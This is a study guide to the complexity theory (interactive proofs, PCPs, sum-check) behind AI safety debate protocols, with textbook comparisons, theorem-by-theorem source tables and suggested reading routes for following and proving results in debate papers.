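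Boaz Barak's AI safety course at Harvard (2025) requires proofs, probability, information theory and machine learning, but not complexity theory, although Barak co-wrote a standard graduate textbook on complexity. The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), a graduate course in Toronto, reaches debate in week 8 and lists no complexity textbook.

That course does suggest the Iliad curriculum, which is the main exception. *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* come from a month-long alignment course for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. The debate module proves that debate decides exactly PSPACE and that adding cross-examination extends this to NEXP, then covers obfuscated arguments, prover–estimator debate and the safety case sketch. But few people have taken the course. According to *What is the Iliad Intensive?*, the April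 2026 cohort had 16 participants, and debate was one of 20 one-day modules.

Complexity courses are more consistent in the reading they recommend. For 2026–27, a course at the Technion in Israel lists the textbook by Sanjeev Arora and Boaz Barak, Thaler's book, and notes from a 2017 Berkeley course by Alessandro Chiesa. The University of Cambridge's undergraduate list includes Arora and Barak's book and Avi Wigderson's *Mathematics and Computation*. The University of Waterloo's *Additional Useful Resources* suggests nine books, including those two, and requires none. The self-study guide *Resources for Learning Computational Complexity Theory* (2021) calls Arora and Barak's book the consensus recommendation, and it appears on all three university lists.

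General complexity courses vary in how much they cover interactive proofs. Tell (2026) added them to a course in Toronto only this year, as part of the last two weeks. The National University of Singapore has offered a whole course on probabilistic proof systems.

### Five textbooks

| Book | Most useful chapters | Assumes | Exercises | Access | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sipser, *Introduction to the Theory of Computation* | 7 and 8, then the part of 10 on interactive proofs | Discrete mathematics | Many, some with solutions | Paid | Several provers, PCPs, efficient provers |
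| Arora and Barak, *Computational Complexity* | 2–5, 7 and 8, then the chapters on PCPs | Ease with proofs and probability | Many, some with hints | Free draft | Efficient provers, a full proof of MIP = NEXP |
| Goldreich, *Computational Complexity: A Conceptual Perspective* | 2, 5 and 9 | Ease with proofs and probability | Many, with guidance | Free draft | Efficient provers |
| Wigderson, *Mathematics and Computation* | 3 and 10 | General mathematical background | None | Free draft | Most proofs |
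| Thaler, *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* | 3–5, 8 and 9 | Probability, some algebra | Some, in the early chapters | Free | Most of the theory of complexity classes |

Sipser's book is the best starting point for readers who know no complexity theory. Many of its proofs begin with a "proof idea", a short explanation of the strategy. The 2021 guide recommends these to people who study without a teacher. Readers can skip the first part, on automata, but they need the definition of a Turing machine from chapter 3. MIT offers free recordings of Sipser's lectures, and the last two are about interactive proofs.

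Arora and Barak cover more ground at a faster pace. Chapter 8 alone includes graph non-isomorphism, public coins, sum-check and IP = PSPACE. Later chapters are numbered differently in the free draft and the printed book, so looking for the PCP material by title is safer.

Goldreich spends more time than Arora and Barak explaining the reasons behind definitions, which helps readers judge a paper that alters the definition of soundness. The 2021 guide recommends Goldreich's book as an alternative to Sipser for a second explanation, and Haines suggests it as background for his notes. Wigderson's book surveys the whole field and helps readers decide what to study, but it won't teach them how to prove results.

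Thaler's book is the closest match for the single-prover protocols in recent AI safety papers. It explains sum-check, the layer-by-layer protocol, Fiat–Shamir and hash-based commitments as parts of working systems, and analyzes how much work the prover and verifier do throughout. It suits readers who know what P and NP are, unless they need to learn why TQBF is PSPACE-complete.

### Lectures and notes

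The most thorough free course on proof systems is Chiesa's *Foundations of Probabilistic Proofs*, from EPFL. Its 27 lectures cover interactive proofs, PCPs and interactive oracle proofs. In an interactive oracle proof, the prover sends a long text in each round and the verifier reads a few places in each text. Most lectures have worksheets. The licence allows anyone to share and adapt the material.

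Students should already know discrete probability, finite fields and polynomials, algorithm analysis, Turing machines and circuits, and the classes P, NP and BPP. The introductory lecture lists background reading for those who don't. The main drawback for self-study is that the course consists of slides, which leave out what a lecturer would say. The Keynote version has animations that the PDF version lacks.

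The notes by Haines, from a 2023 summer school at the Australian National University, are much shorter. They go from the definition of NP to sum-check in about twenty pages. They prove that IP lies within PSPACE, but state without proof that the two are equal. The notes contain some slips, such as using the same name for the sets of isomorphic and non-isomorphic pairs of graphs, and using one variable name twice in the definition of the polynomial hierarchy.

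Many of the diagrams in those notes are Chiesa's, and the Berkeley course on the Technion's list was an early version of the EPFL course. A student stuck on one of these three sources will therefore get a more independent explanation from Thaler or from Arora and Barak.

The 2021 guide recommends Ryan O'Donnell's free video lectures from Carnegie Mellon University for general complexity theory. It suggests watching the second half of the undergraduate course, then the first half of the graduate course.

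Sources also differ in how they count rounds and in the terms they use. In EPFL's Lecture 22, replacing private coins with public ones takes "a single additional round", whereas other accounts give two extra messages. These agree, because a round in the lecture is one message in each direction. Some sources state the completeness error instead of completeness. An error of 1/3 means that the honest prover succeeds with probability at least 2/3. Haines writes "decision problem" where others write "language".

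### Where to learn each theorem

| Result | Best place to start | Another source |
|---|---|---|
| NP-completeness and the time hierarchy | Sipser, chapters 7 and 9 | Arora and Barak, chapters 2 and 3 |
| TQBF is PSPACE-complete | Sipser, Theorem 8.9 | EPFL, Lecture 03 |
| Graph non-isomorphism, IP ⊆ PSPACE, repetition | EPFL, Lecture 01 | Haines, chapter 2 |
| Public coins can replace private coins | EPFL, Lecture 22 | Arora and Barak, chapter 8 |
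| AM[k] = AM for constant k | Babai and Moran's 1988 paper | Arora and Barak, chapter 8 |
| Sum-check | Thaler, chapter 4 | EPFL, Lecture 02 |
| IP = PSPACE | EPFL, Lecture 03 | Sipser, chapter 10 |
| Debate decides exactly PSPACE | Irving and colleagues, section 2.2 | Sipser, chapter 8, on games |
| Debate with a judge who reads O(log n) bits | Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026), sections 2–4 | – |
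| MIP = NEXP | EPFL, Lecture 11, in its PCP form | Babai, Fortnow and Lund's 1991 paper |
| Cross-examination reaches NEXP | *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*, module E.1 | Barnes and colleagues |
| PCP theorem | EPFL, Lectures 19–21 | Arora and Barak, chapters on PCPs |
| Parallel repetition with one or several provers | EPFL, Lecture 25 | – |
| Oracles and relativization | Arora and Barak, chapter 3 | The survey by Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues |
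| Layer-by-layer protocol | Thaler, chapter 4 | EPFL, Lecture 04 |
| Kilian's protocol | EPFL, Lecture 06 | Thaler, chapter 9 |
| Fiat–Shamir | Thaler, chapter 5 | – |
| Limits on short statistical proofs | EPFL, Lecture 23 | – |
| Proofs for robust oracle computations | Chen and colleagues, section 2 | – |
| Doubly-efficient and prover–estimator debate | The papers themselves | *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*, module E.1, for prover–estimator debate |

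### Why debate has to be learned from papers

The textbooks contain the mathematics behind the original debate theorem but present it as a fact about games, so a reader who looks up "debate" or "competing provers" in an index could easily miss it. Sipser's "formula game" is the game from the proof by Irving and colleagues, without the judge.

Beyond that theorem, textbooks contain little about provers with opposite goals, and none of the 27 EPFL lectures is about them. The closest thing to a textbook chapter is Feigenbaum's 1998 survey, which covers competing provers and PCP-like debates. It predates the use of debate in AI safety, so it doesn't cover doubly-efficient debate, obfuscated arguments or stability.

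Learning from papers has drawbacks. Definitions change from one paper to the next, and recent preprints can contain slips that a textbook's editors would probably have caught. For instance, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026) introduces the input x as known to the verifier but not to the provers, but two paragraphs of remarks later both provers see x, and the proofs depend on this.

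That paper is nevertheless a good one to practise on, because its proofs are short and need no algebra. One lemma shows that a round of debate can be deleted if the judge never reads either debater's move in it, even though later moves could depend on that round. In the proof, the honest debater pretends that the opponent played 0 in the missing round and carries on from there. This still wins, because the honest strategy wins against every opponent, including one who really played 0.

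A second exercise is to close a small gap in the lower bound. The paper observes that a judge who reads ℓ bits can reach at most 2^ℓ different positions, which shows that ℓ is at least log n if the answer depends on all n input bits. But the corollary states that ℓ is strictly greater than log n. To prove this, note that the judge's first read is always at the same position, the second can be at either of two, the third at any of four, and so on. The total is

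1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(ℓ−1) = 2^ℓ − 1.

With three reads, the judge can reach only seven positions, so an eight-bit input needs at least four.

### What is out of date

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 affects some teaching material. In EPFL's Lecture 24, the randomized version of the hypothesis rules out PCPs for SAT in which the verifier reads just one symbol from a small alphabet. (With a huge alphabet, one symbol could contain a whole satisfying assignment.)

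The reasoning behind such results is still correct. If the verifier reads only one symbol, the best symbol for each position doesn't depend on the others. An algorithm can therefore sample the verifier's coins many times, pick the best symbol for each position separately, and estimate how often the best possible proof would pass. If the proof were short, this would decide SAT fast enough to refute the hypothesis, which is not a contradiction because the hypothesis is false.

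Teachers can repair the argument with a weaker assumption, that SAT has no polynomial-time randomized algorithm. This still rules out one-query PCPs of polynomial length, but it doesn't rule out much longer ones. The same lecture shows that PCPs with two queries to a binary alphabet are trivial, and that result needs no repair. If the verifier always accepts correct proofs, its checks amount to a formula with two variables per clause, and a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether such a formula is satisfiable.

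Courses on fine-grained complexity, which studies exact running times within P, need larger changes. Roei Tell added fine-grained lower bounds to the Toronto course in early 2026, and many bounds of this kind assume the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is also false. Goldreich's 2017 survey of doubly-efficient proofs needs a similar warning about its conjecture on cliques (sets of vertices that are all connected to each other).

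Other passages are out of date. Arora and Barak's book and the 2013 edition of Sipser's predate Babai's 2015 announcement of the first n^(polylog n) algorithm for graph isomorphism, so neither is a good guide to how hard that problem is. Thaler's 2022 book predates the 2025 attack on a Fiat–Shamir protocol used in practice, so its chapter on Fiat–Shamir is best read with the paper on that attack.

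AISI's list of open problems also needs checking, because it refers to the original definition of stability in prover–estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues replaced that definition in July 2026, so some of the problems may have changed or disappeared.

### A suggested route for following the papers

This reading order is for someone who wants to understand what a debate or prover–verifier paper proves. Like the next one, it is a suggestion based on what the sources contain, not on results with students.

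1. Read Sipser's chapters 7 and 8, up to the formula game. As an exercise, write down a quantified formula with three variables, decide who wins, and then reverse the order of the quantifiers.
2. Read section 2 of the 2018 debate paper, including the part that BlueDot Impact lets readers skip. Find the two words in the statement of Theorem 1 that call for debaters with unlimited computing power. (They are "optimal play".)
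3. Work through EPFL's Lectures 01 and 02 with their worksheets, or Haines's chapters 2 and 3 for a version in prose. Then run sum-check by hand on (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂ or x₃), which has four satisfying assignments. The honest first message is 1 + 2X. Afterwards, play a prover who claims five assignments.
4. Read sections 2 and 3 of *Debate is efficient with your time*, and try the two exercises above before looking at the proofs.
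5. Read the debate papers in order of publication: Barnes and colleagues on cross-examination, Barnes and Christiano on obfuscated arguments, the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, and the revised paper on prover–estimator debate. For each theorem, write out the soundness condition with every "for all" and "there exists" in order.
6. Read the first two sections of Chen and colleagues for the case against relying on two debaters. Readers who care more about training can go from step 3 to Hammond and Adam-Day, which AISI recommends first on prover–verifier games, and then to Kirchner and colleagues and Amit and colleagues.

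This route leaves out the proofs of MIP = NEXP and the PCP theorem because they are long and most debate papers use only the theorem statements.

### A suggested route for proving new results

Someone who wants to design a protocol or prove an impossibility result needs to be able to change these proofs, which takes much more practice.

1. Study chapters 2–8 of Arora and Barak and do a good share of the exercises. Use Sipser or Goldreich when a proof is too brief.
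2. Take EPFL's Lectures 01–12 with their worksheets, and read Thaler's chapters 3 and 4 alongside them. Implement sum-check, then write a cheating prover and compare its success rate with the bound.
3. Continue with Lectures 19–25. Proofs of proximity and robustness, which appear in Lectures 19–21, are close to the tools that Chen and colleagues use for human oracles. Rewrite the argument about one-query PCPs without the Exponential Time Hypothesis.
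4. Learn to work with oracles from Arora and Barak's chapter 3. Then prove that the debate theorem holds relative to every oracle, and find the exact line at which the proof of IP = PSPACE fails.
5. Work through the Iliad module on debate. Prove that cross-examination reaches NEXP before reading the solution.
6. Read the debate papers in full. Prover–estimator debate also requires some online convex optimisation, the theory behind its gradient-descent argument, which complexity textbooks don't usually teach. The Lean version of the theorem on doubly-efficient debate is useful for checking which assumptions a proof really needs.
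7. Choose an open problem. AISI lists ten on debate protocols alone. Several suit this training, such as whether techniques from multi-prover proofs could bring counterarguments and cross-examination back into prover–estimator debate. Another asks for a counterpart of error correction that turns a fragile argument in ordinary language into a stable one. A third asks for protocols in which Bob needs less computing power than he does now.
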